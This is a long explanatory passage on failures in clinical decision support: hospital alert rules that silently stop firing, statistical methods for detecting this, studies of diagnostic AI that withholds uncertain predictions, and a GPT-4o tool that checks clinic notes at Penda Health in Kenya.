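The Leapfrog test measures how many dangerous orders a hospital's software lets through on the day of the test, but not how long a rule has been failing or why. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the history of two prompts that failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital called them alerts, but both were reminders in the sense used here.

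### A drug with a new code

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so its outpatient record system showed a reminder when a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year.

The rule found these patients by searching for amiodarone's internal code, which was 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it later had the new code, so the rule did not cover them.

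This failure was hard to see. It made no difference for the first year, because no new patient was due a reminder yet. After that, reminders slowly became less frequent as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code. A doctor who still saw the reminder for long-standing patients had good reason to think it still worked.

In February 2013, more than three years after the change, Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system for another study and chose this reminder as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

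Wright and colleagues estimated the loss by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the failure, allowing for quieter weekends, and projecting the trend across the gap. The reminder should have appeared 33,293 times but appeared 23,519 times, so 9,774 prompts, or 29%, were missing. Since the first year was unaffected, the share missing after that must have been higher, probably around 40%. Fewer patients were affected than prompts lost, because the same reminder could appear several times for one patient.

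### Two stray conditions

After this chance discovery, the researchers graphed all 201 active rules and looked for odd patterns. They immediately noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped altogether, and resumed in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds had continued throughout.

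The cause was hard to trace. Staff were supposed to record every change to a rule in a database, but it contained no entry for this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log showed that someone had edited the rule around the right times, but a fault in the logging software made it impossible to work out the order of the edits. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and read the rule as it had stood at the time.

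Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's gender and one about smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The system treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could not fire for anyone. Wright and colleagues suggest that an employee meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, the hospital would have tested only the intended rule, because it did not routinely check that the others still worked.

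The failure lasted 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 prompts, about 208 a day, never appeared. Someone eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording the change. By the time the researchers learned that the reminder had failed, it had been working again for more than a year.

### Why users rarely report a missing prompt

The two other malfunctions in the series produced wrong prompts. After a software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed many reminders about mammograms and cholesterol tests. In the other case, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes broke down, so doctors saw suggestions to start aspirin or a similar drug for patients who were already taking one.

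| Malfunction | Duration | Prompts lost or added | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder | Over three years | 9,774 lost | Chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead reminder | 850 days | 176,708 lost | Graphs, after it had ended |
| All reminders, after an upgrade | A few days | 859,182 added | Reports from users |
| Aspirin reminder | 19 days | 69,592 added | Reports from users |

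Users reported both sets of wrong prompts almost at once. To report a missing prompt, a doctor has to know that the rule exists and realise that the patient meets its conditions. But a doctor who already realises that a child is due a lead test doesn't need the prompt, and will usually just order the test without reporting the problem.

Even a doctor who wonders why an alert didn't appear can find innocent explanations. The patient may have already had the test, or the hospital may have retired the alert. Doctors who see too many alerts may also be glad to see fewer.

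*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, is a later collection of malfunctions from across the United States. In one case, a hospital used an outside service to check whether the scans that doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection fault stopped the service's alerts for four days. The rule normally fired more than 1,000 times a day, so doctors did not receive about 4,000 prompts, and nobody complained. The hospital found out because automated monitoring showed that the number of alerts had dropped to zero.

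Even when someone notices a fault, the right person may not hear about it. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety.

### How common the malfunctions are

Wright's group found only two earlier reports of similar malfunctions, both more than 20 years old. To learn whether other hospitals had the same problem, they emailed a survey to a professional association's mailing list for chief medical information officers, the senior staff responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 (about two-thirds) saw one at least yearly.

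The sample was small and, according to Wright and colleagues, not representative. Officers who had experienced malfunctions may have been more willing to respond. The questions also covered malfunctions of every kind, so the 93% is not the share of hospitals that had lost prompts. The survey may also have missed some malfunctions, because officers could report only those they knew about. Most had learned of them from users, who tend to overlook missing prompts, and 18 of the 29 had little or no confidence that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. David Bates, one of the researchers, told Health Data Management that they did not have "a robust handle" on how widespread the problem was. The survey is good evidence that Brigham and Women's was not unusual, but it can't be used to estimate a rate.

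The later collection gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It contains 68 malfunctions from 14 hospitals and health systems. The researchers gathered them from 92 interviews, an online form, records of how often rules fired, and the comments that doctors typed when they dismissed an alert. They sorted the causes as follows:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sound design, but a mistake in building the rule | 14 |
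| Mistake in the design itself | 11 |
| New code or term that nobody added to the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving rules between computer environments, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| Change in the values or units that the rule depended on | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Displayed text that did not match the rule | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
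| Change to a component that another rule also used | 1 |

The amiodarone failure belongs in the group involving new codes, and the collection includes a similar case. One medical center had a reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine, a drug sold under several brand names. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the rule that triggered the reminder. Doctors then saw the reminder for patients on the older brands but not for those on Equetro.

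In 18 of the 68 cases a rule failed to fire, and in 33 it fired when it should not have. Most of the rest involved the wrong text or suggested action. Missing prompts are probably undercounted, because 37 of the 68 malfunctions were found through users, who are less likely to notice a prompt that never appears.

A scoping review published in 2024 found 28 articles describing 130 malfunctions of rule-based systems, and the 68 above presumably account for about half of them. The review added hardware errors, organisational policies and data sources to the list of causes. Small errors in a rule's lists of codes also continue to cause malfunctions. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving how a drug enters the body, some of which left doctors without an alert. A common cause was a list that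 included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. For example, a rule might count a patient who uses a skin cream as already taking the drug, and so never suggest the tablets.

### Counting how often a rule fires

If users won't report missing prompts, a hospital can monitor the number of prompts. The difficulty is telling a failure from an ordinary quiet week. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average.

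A rule that fires 40 times a week on average has a standard deviation of about 6.3. Three standard deviations below the average is 21, and a lower count would occur by chance in about one week in 2,700. A hospital that flagged counts below 21 for 200 such rules would have about four false alarms a year, which is manageable.

A rule that fires twice a week on average is much harder to monitor than one that fires often. Even when it is working, it has a 13.5% chance of not firing for a week, a 1.8% chance for two weeks, and a 0.25% chance for three. It therefore takes about three weeks without an alert before chance becomes an implausible explanation for a single rule. With 200 such rules, all working, there would still be roughly a 40% chance that at least one would not fire in any given three weeks. Failures take longest to detect from the counts when prompts are rare, and rare prompts can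 be the ones that matter most.

Partial failures are also hard to detect. If the rule that fires 40 times a week lost 30% of its prompts, about the share the thyroid reminder lost overall, it would average 28 a week. Only about one week in 14 would then fall below the limit of 21. Control charts, which plot each count against such limits, therefore often include a test for runs, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. That test would probably detect a sudden drop to 28 in about two months. A gradual decline is harder to detect, because if the chart keeps updating its average, the average may fall along with the counts.

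Real alert counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. They change with weekends, seasons and the number of patients, and one patient can set off the same rule repeatedly. If 40 firings a week came from ten patients who each set off the rule four times, the standard deviation would double to 12.6, and the lower limit would fall from 21 to about 2.

### Monitoring on real alert records

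Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for such malfunctions in five years of records from a hospital in Portland, Oregon. The hospital used a record system from Epic, a large commercial supplier, whereas the Brigham system was built in-house. One of the researchers looked at a graph for each of 226 rules and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The team found that four were malfunctions and eight reflected expected changes. They could not explain the other nine, some of which may also have been malfunctions.

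Three of the four confirmed malfunctions had cost the hospital prompts:

- An alert was supposed to steer doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin to a standard set of orders. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance the pharmacy put the real entry on the list, doctors chose that one, and the alert dropped from 60 or more a month to fewer than ten. It still fired occasionally for doctors who had saved the dummy entry among their favourites.
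- Staff switched off a reminder about flu vaccination at the end of each flu season and forgot to switch it back on for two of the seasons.
- A reminder to record the height of cancer patients, which affects the dose of many chemotherapy drugs, applied to a department that no longer existed in the record system.

The fourth malfunction at least doubled the number of prompts about heart medication. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study, so even unwanted prompts can go unnoticed if there are not too many.

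Kassakian and colleagues then tested whether control charts could replace a researcher's visual inspection. Only 154 of the 226 rules had a stable enough history to chart. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that had looked odd to the researcher, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 that had looked normal to him, so he had picked out only 29% of the flagged rules.

Both figures measure agreement with one person's judgement of the graphs, and most of what he picked out was not a confirmed malfunction. Even if all four malfunctions were among the 62 flagged rules, staff would have had to check about 15 rules for each one they found. That is a fair amount of work, though it covers five years of records. The charts help narrow the search, but a person still has to find out why a count changed.

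More elaborate statistical methods help somewhat, but no single method detects every kind of failure. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six models on four alerts at Brigham and Women's that were known to have failed. Five of the models detected anomalies in the lead reminder and in a reminder about pneumonia vaccination, but only the sixth detected the slow decline of the amiodarone reminder. A hospital does not know in advance which kind of failure it will have, so it would need to run several models and deal with the false alarms from all of them.

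### Rules that never worked

These methods compare a rule with its own past, so they cannot find a rule that has been faulty from the start. The graph is steady at zero for a rule that has never fired, and steady but too low for one that covers only some of the right patients, so neither fault is visible. One rule in the 2018 collection was meant for patients on any kind of heparin, another blood thinner. The expert who specified it listed only the older form, so it never fired for patients on the newer ones.

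This gap is large because just over half of the malfunctions in that collection (37 of 68) had been present since the rule went live. To find them, a hospital can use another source to estimate how often the rule should fire, such as a count of the patients in its records who meet the intended conditions. It can also review a sample of cases in which the rule did not fire, or work out in advance how a rule might fail.

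Monitoring the data that a rule depends on can also help detect failures. An analyst found the carbamazepine failure by noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for one of the older brands, which led to the discovery that doctors had switched to Equetro. The number of reminders might have fallen only modestly.

*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert, which advised doctors on treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Most came from mistakes in designing or building the alert. The researchers traced the malfunctions mainly through doctors' comments and later reviews of patients' charts. Few alerts get as much scrutiny as one being tested in a clinical trial, so similar faults in ordinary alerts probably last longer.

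### Harm to patients

There is little evidence on harm to patients. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (2022), a legal analysis, reports that serious lapses attributed to decision support have harmed patients in some cases, but it counts errors encouraged by a confusing screen as well as faults in the software itself. The researchers who compiled the 68 malfunctions considered classifying them by their effect on patients but gave up for lack of data. In the 2024 scoping review, only 29 of the 130 malfunctions had any description of their potential impact on care.

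Wright and colleagues counted the prompts lost from the two Brigham reminders, but not the tests missed as a result. McDonald's response rates can't be used to convert these counts into missed tests, because one child could account for many of the 176,708 prompts. Some doctors would also have ordered the test without a reminder, and some children who missed it at two would have had another chance when the reminder for three-year-olds appeared. Others may have gone untested while they had high blood lead levels.

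Researchers could probably answer part of this question from the hospital's records. The lead reminder stopped and restarted for reasons unrelated to the children, and the reminders for other ages continued, which makes the failure a natural experiment. If fewer two-year-olds had lead tests during the 850 days than before or after, while testing at other ages held steady, the difference would measure the effect of losing the reminder. To tell whether clinicians only lost the reminder's benefit or tested less than they would have if it had never existed, researchers would also need testing rates from before the hospital introduced it.

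## Diagnostic AI that withholds uncertain predictions

Some diagnostic AI is designed to show no prediction rather than a bad one, so its silence is deliberate, unlike that of a broken hospital rule. Researchers call this selective prediction, or deferral. The model, or a second model that checks it, rates how reliable each prediction is, and the software hides those below a threshold.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right. If half of the 200 least reliable predictions are wrong, hiding all 200 leaves 800 on the screen, 100 of them wrong. The error rate among visible predictions falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the clinician also loses 100 correct predictions.

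Developers mostly test the technique on stored data. They collect the model's predictions and clinicians' unaided decisions on the same cases, then calculate how well the two would have done together:

joint accuracy = (share shown × accuracy with a prediction) + (share hidden × accuracy after an abstention)

The clinicians in such a calculation have never seen an abstention, so developers use their unaided accuracy for the last term. This assumes that clinicians who learn that the model has abstained will decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

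### "The model defers to you"

The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and COPD, a chronic lung disease, though a patient may have several of these or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so clinicians had to make three separate decisions for every patient. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

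Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. The researchers then introduced a model that gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the disease was likely. For the last six cases, 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134, chosen at random, had a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". To continue, they had to pick the correct explanation of this message, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

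The researchers selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions, from 23 patients, to hide. The model was right on about 10% of those 28 predictions, compared with 91% of the other 107. Three of each clinician's last six cases came from those 23 patients. Almost all of these patients also had at least one visible score, so a clinician who saw a deferral usually saw a prediction about another disease beside it.

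The table shows treatment decisions for the 28 selected predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Missed treatments are shown as a share of the cases that needed the treatment, and unnecessary treatments are shown as a share of the cases that didn't.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% (47–75) | 40% (18–67) | 31% (22–42) |
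| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% (36–65) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (31–53) |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% (40–69) | 41% (19–68) | 42% (31–53) |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the unaided level but did not reduce missed ones. Clinicians missed a needed treatment about as often after a deferral as when the model had wrongly scored the disease as unlikely. Missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points compared with no AI, a relative increase of 35%, and taken at face value, the whole increase is induced harm.

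The intervals are wide, partly because they rest on only 28 predictions. But every row uses the same 28, so the differences between rows are more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The true fall may also be smaller, because the columns come from separate statistical models and are slightly inconsistent. Error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of 58% or 59% rather than 55%.

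### The same accuracy with more omissions

The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and it recovered better than treatment accuracy. In the first version of the paper, diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and 64% when those predictions were hidden. A later revision changed these estimates to 63%, 53% and 62%. In the first version, clinicians also missed 18% more diagnoses after a deferral than with no AI, but their accuracy barely differed because they made slightly fewer false diagnoses.

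An invented example shows how this works, with 100 patients who have a disease and 100 who don't:

| | No AI | After an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses missed | 30 | 40 |
| False diagnoses | 40 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 130 | 130 |
| Harm, if a missed diagnosis counts double | 100 | 110 |

Accuracy is 65% in both columns, but the patients in the second are worse off if missing a disease is worse than diagnosing one they don't have. Jabbour and colleagues think this may be true of acute respiratory failure, where delayed antibiotics can be dangerous.

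The software still improved treatment accuracy across all 135 predictions. On the 107 that it always showed, accuracy rose from 77% without AI to 83% with selective prediction. Weighting the shown and hidden sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 74% without AI and 77% with selective prediction. A simulation that assumed unaided accuracy for the hidden predictions would have produced a figure of about 79%. An error of less than two points is easy to overlook, which may be why the assumption lasted so long.

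Missed treatments on the visible predictions fell from 29% to 22%, but the change was not statistically significant. If the software prevents 7 missed treatments per 100 visible predictions and adds 11 per 100 hidden ones, it reduces the total as long as it hides fewer than about two in five. Hiding the wrong predictions also prevented unnecessary treatments, so *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on how medical models express confidence, goes too far in citing the experiment as evidence that deferral only relocates error. But the extra missed treatments did occur where clinicians most needed help. Without AI, clinicians were right on 62% of the hidden cases and 77% of the rest, so they and the model tended to do worse on the same cases.

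### Why clinicians might treat less after an abstention

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as weak evidence that the disease was absent, as some of Alberdi's readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. Or the visible scores may have drawn attention away from the hidden diagnosis. If the model gives heart failure a score of 90, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not consider pneumonia.

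The second explanation might account for a more favourable result from Bondi and colleagues, who found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in a conservation task. Their participants saw either all of the AI's output or none, so no neighbouring prediction could influence them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding all three scores for some patients and only one for others.

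Neither explanation fits the treatment figures neatly. Both should make clinicians less willing to treat the hidden condition, whether or not the patient has it. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for mammogram readers, a threshold strict enough to raise missed treatments from 31% to 42% would have cut unnecessary treatments from 40% to about 29%, but the actual figure was 41%. The 41% estimate is imprecise enough to allow for 29%, and false diagnoses did fall slightly, but a stricter threshold combined with less careful reading would fit better, because careless reading increases both kinds of error.

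Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17), so they may have understood that a deferral marks a difficult case. If this led them to examine the cases more carefully, they still missed treatments more often than they did without AI.

Experience with decision support tools seemed to help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points after a deferral among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced group were older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to formally test differences like this. Length of training probably does not explain the gap, though, because missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If experience matters, the harm may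 shrink as clinicians get used to deferrals. Instructions alone did not prevent it, since everyone in the group had identified the correct meaning of the message beforehand. Skitka's training about omission errors failed in much the same way.

### Order, oracle and announcement

Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so growing tired or careless during the survey, which took about 20 minutes, could have led them to miss more treatments in the later cases. Missed treatments rose by 10 and 11 points in the two groups. The wrong scores are enough to explain the rise among clinicians who saw them. Among those who saw deferrals, either the deferral message or tiredness could have caused it. Tiredness doesn't easily explain why unnecessary treatments stayed at the unaided level or why experienced clinicians hardly changed, but a third group that did all nine cases without AI would have settled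 the question.

The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this weakness, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups saw AI in the same positions. It supports the claim that hiding wrong predictions reduces unnecessary treatments, but gives no sign that hiding them reduces missed treatments.

The hiding mechanism was unrealistically good. The researchers looked up the correct diagnoses and hid every prediction they classed as inaccurate, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the mechanism. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong, so it will show some bad ones and hide more good ones. *OmniMed-Jev* cites research from 2026 that found models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. A hospital should therefore expect a smaller recovery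 in accuracy than the experiment found.

The software in the experiment also displayed a message for every abstention. The experiment did not test what happens when a score is missing without explanation, so that a clinician cannot tell an abstention from other causes of a missing score. An unannounced abstention might do more harm, because the clinician could take the visible scores as the complete result. It might do less if the wording of the message was what discouraged treatment.

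Clinicians answered only once, after seeing the scores, so the study measures whether they missed a disease. It can't show whether a deferral would lead them to abandon a diagnosis they had already made, or to keep a wrong one. As in Lyell's prescribing experiment, no real patient could be harmed.

### Which patients lose their predictions

If a model is less reliable for one group of patients, the software will hide more of its predictions about them. This spares those patients some errors but also gives them less help from the model. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this effect using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

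The two tasks were to predict, when a patient arrived, whether they would die or need intensive care within a day, and whether a discharged patient would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that were probably wrong or uncertain. The researchers tried three versions of the auditor.

Simulated clinicians followed fixed rules. They changed their minds only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always accepted its prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a serious complaint. For other patients they accepted it 20% of the time.

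The table gives the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well decisions separate patients who had the bad outcome from those who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Task and hospital | AI alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
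| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped at discharge, where clinicians outperformed the model and would otherwise have followed its mistakes. At Beth Israel, though, clinicians did even better with no AI. On arrival, where the model outperformed clinicians, hiding predictions lost much of the model's benefit.

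Brown and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates between white and other patients, older and younger patients, and men and others. For each pair of groups, they calculated the gap in the share of bad outcomes correctly predicted and the gap in the false alarm rate, then averaged the two. For example, gaps of 10 and 4 percentage points give a score of 7 points, and a system with equal rates for both groups scores zero.

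The feared harm to particular groups did not appear. With the realistic model, hiding some predictions was fairer than showing them all in most comparisons. Where the model outperformed clinicians, hiding some predictions was also at least as fair as leaving clinicians to work alone. Where clinicians outperformed the model, leaving them to work alone was either fairer than hiding some predictions or not measurably different.

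However, the simulation could not have produced the omissions that Jabbour and colleagues found. Simulated clinicians who see no prediction keep their own decision, an assumption that their experiment called into question. A visible prediction can only make simulated clinicians more worried, so neither showing nor hiding one can lead them to miss a patient they would have caught alone. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert.

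The simulation assumes that clinicians ignore abstentions, and this matters for fairness. Suppose the software hides 10% of predictions for one group of patients and 30% for another, and that clinicians working alone miss the same share of treatments in both. In Jabbour's results, clinicians miss 7 percentage points fewer treatments when they see a prediction than when they work alone, and 11 points more when the prediction is hidden. At those rates, missed treatments fall by 5.2 points in the first group and 1.6 in the second, a gap of 3.6 points. If clinicians ignored abstentions, the gap would be 1.4 points.

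Brown and colleagues propose a trial with three groups of clinicians: one that sees every prediction, one that sees only those the auditor lets through, and one with no AI. This design would also avoid the problem of order in Jabbour's experiment.

### Advice that follows an abstention

The closest thing to a follow-up in 2026 was *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues), which studied members of the public making financial decisions. It analysed data from 455 participants, who each made eight choices about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random. The other group received advice every time. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether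 their choices had been right.

The main measure was how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, abstentions raised this rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In Meyer's terms, this is an effect on compliance, because the AI's abstentions on some decisions changed how people responded when it later gave advice.

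Abstention mostly prevented a decline in self-rated experts' acceptance of advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it less and less, from 56.7% to 41.4% of the time, while those who had seen abstentions kept accepting it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but by the paper's estimate this accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

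The comparison also somewhat favoured abstention, because on the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group was advised to choose a different, equally good option, even if their first choice had been fine. Such advice could irritate a confident person, although the researchers found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

Because the abstentions were random, they did not indicate how difficult a decision was, and the task involved no patients whose disease could be missed. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the rise in missed treatments. If its result holds for doctors, a confident doctor might act more readily on the next prompt and still miss a case of pneumonia whose score the software had withheld.

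## A language model that checks clinic notes in Kenya and Nigeria

The software in Jabbour's experiment could hide or show only three scores per patient. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can comment on anything in a patient's notes, so it can also miss a problem anywhere in them. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses such a model to check notes while clinicians write them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as interns, and then treat every kind of complaint.

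*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When a clinician fills in a field and moves on, the system sends the model everything entered so far, with a summary of local guidelines and some example answers. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

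Green means no concerns, and a check mark appears. Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

The first version showed nothing when the model flagged no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the check mark to stop this. The mark removes one doubt about an empty screen by showing that the software ran. But it is also an explicit all-clear, like the green bar in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. One clinician wrote in a survey that the tool "helps one know when they are on the right track".

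### When to interrupt

Penda first planned to run the model only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Even a correct prompt was not much use at that point, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician leaves a field in the notes.

Responses also slowed as more clinicians used the tool at the same time, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which for some was a big change in how they worked.

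The other difficulty was deciding how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. Penda chose to include missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. In early tests the model also gave red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues write that these requests were not unreasonable, but that meeting them all would have changed clinicians' note-taking too drastically. Penda therefore loosened the threshold. A clinician can now leave out a useful question and get no pop-up, because Penda decided that asking for it would take too much of clinicians' attention.

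### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, although the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the model still ran, but the system stored its responses without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

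In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so most errors remained.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and nearly all the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians did not know which group each case came from, which gives some protection against bias, but they judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

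In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one field still red, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians, showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and appointed enthusiasts at each clinic. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Clinicians' first drafts also improved with the tool. The share of their visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one field fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned something from the alerts, unlike the residents who received McDonald's reminders.

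The fall in red first drafts is also evidence against complacency, because clinicians who left the checking to the model should have written worse first drafts. But this evidence covers only problems that the model flags. Clinicians might learn to record the details it usually flags as missing and become less careful about things it never flags, and the number of red first drafts would still fall.

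### Errors behind a green check mark

Korom and colleagues did not audit the green responses directly, but they did compare the physicians' ratings with the model's final colour for each part of the visit. The table shows how often physicians found a clinically meaningful error:

| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
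| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

When the model flagged no problem with a treatment, physicians still found an error a third of the time. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether the clinician had made a mistake.

The paper does not give the number of visits behind each percentage, but the widths of the confidence intervals allow an estimate. Roughly 40% of diagnoses and 17% of treatments ended with a green response. A green response therefore lowered the chance of a diagnostic error from about 30% to 20%, and the chance of a treatment error from about 53% to 34%. Penda's check mark is much weaker reassurance than silence in the worked example at the beginning, which lowered the chance of an error from 5% to 1.2%.

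By the same estimate, about 28% of the diagnostic errors and 11% of the treatment errors were in fields that ended green. More than half of each kind were in fields that ended yellow. A clinician who never opens the bell is effectively not prompted about the errors in yellow fields, even though the software has produced a prompt. Some of the yellow and red responses may also have concerned a different problem from the one the physician noticed.

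The physicians' ratings are not very reliable. By a rough calculation from the published agreement figures, when one physician found a treatment error, a second would have found one in the same visit about 63% of the time, compared with about 53% for a visit picked at random. Some of the errors found in visits with green check marks are therefore matters of opinion. But the physicians could see only what the clinician had written down, so they would have missed any error that wasn't apparent from the notes.

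The table also can't show whether the check mark made anyone less careful, because it includes visits by clinicians without the tool, who never saw a colour. To find any harm the check mark caused, a researcher would have to compare drafts that received a visible green check mark with similar drafts whose green response stayed hidden. The German breast screening study allowed a similar comparison for its "normal" tags, and Penda stored the data needed to make one here.

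Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of the seven, the tool had not suggested a safer course. These three reports involved a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician had missed. In another three, clinicians had not seen or had not followed the tool's warnings. One of these patients was an infant who died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

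Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice never actively caused harm. This conclusion covers only the advice the tool gave, not what clinicians might have checked for themselves without it.

### The randomised trial

A trial with patients' health as its main outcome followed almost at once. It ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but, according to the paper, had no part in the design or analysis.

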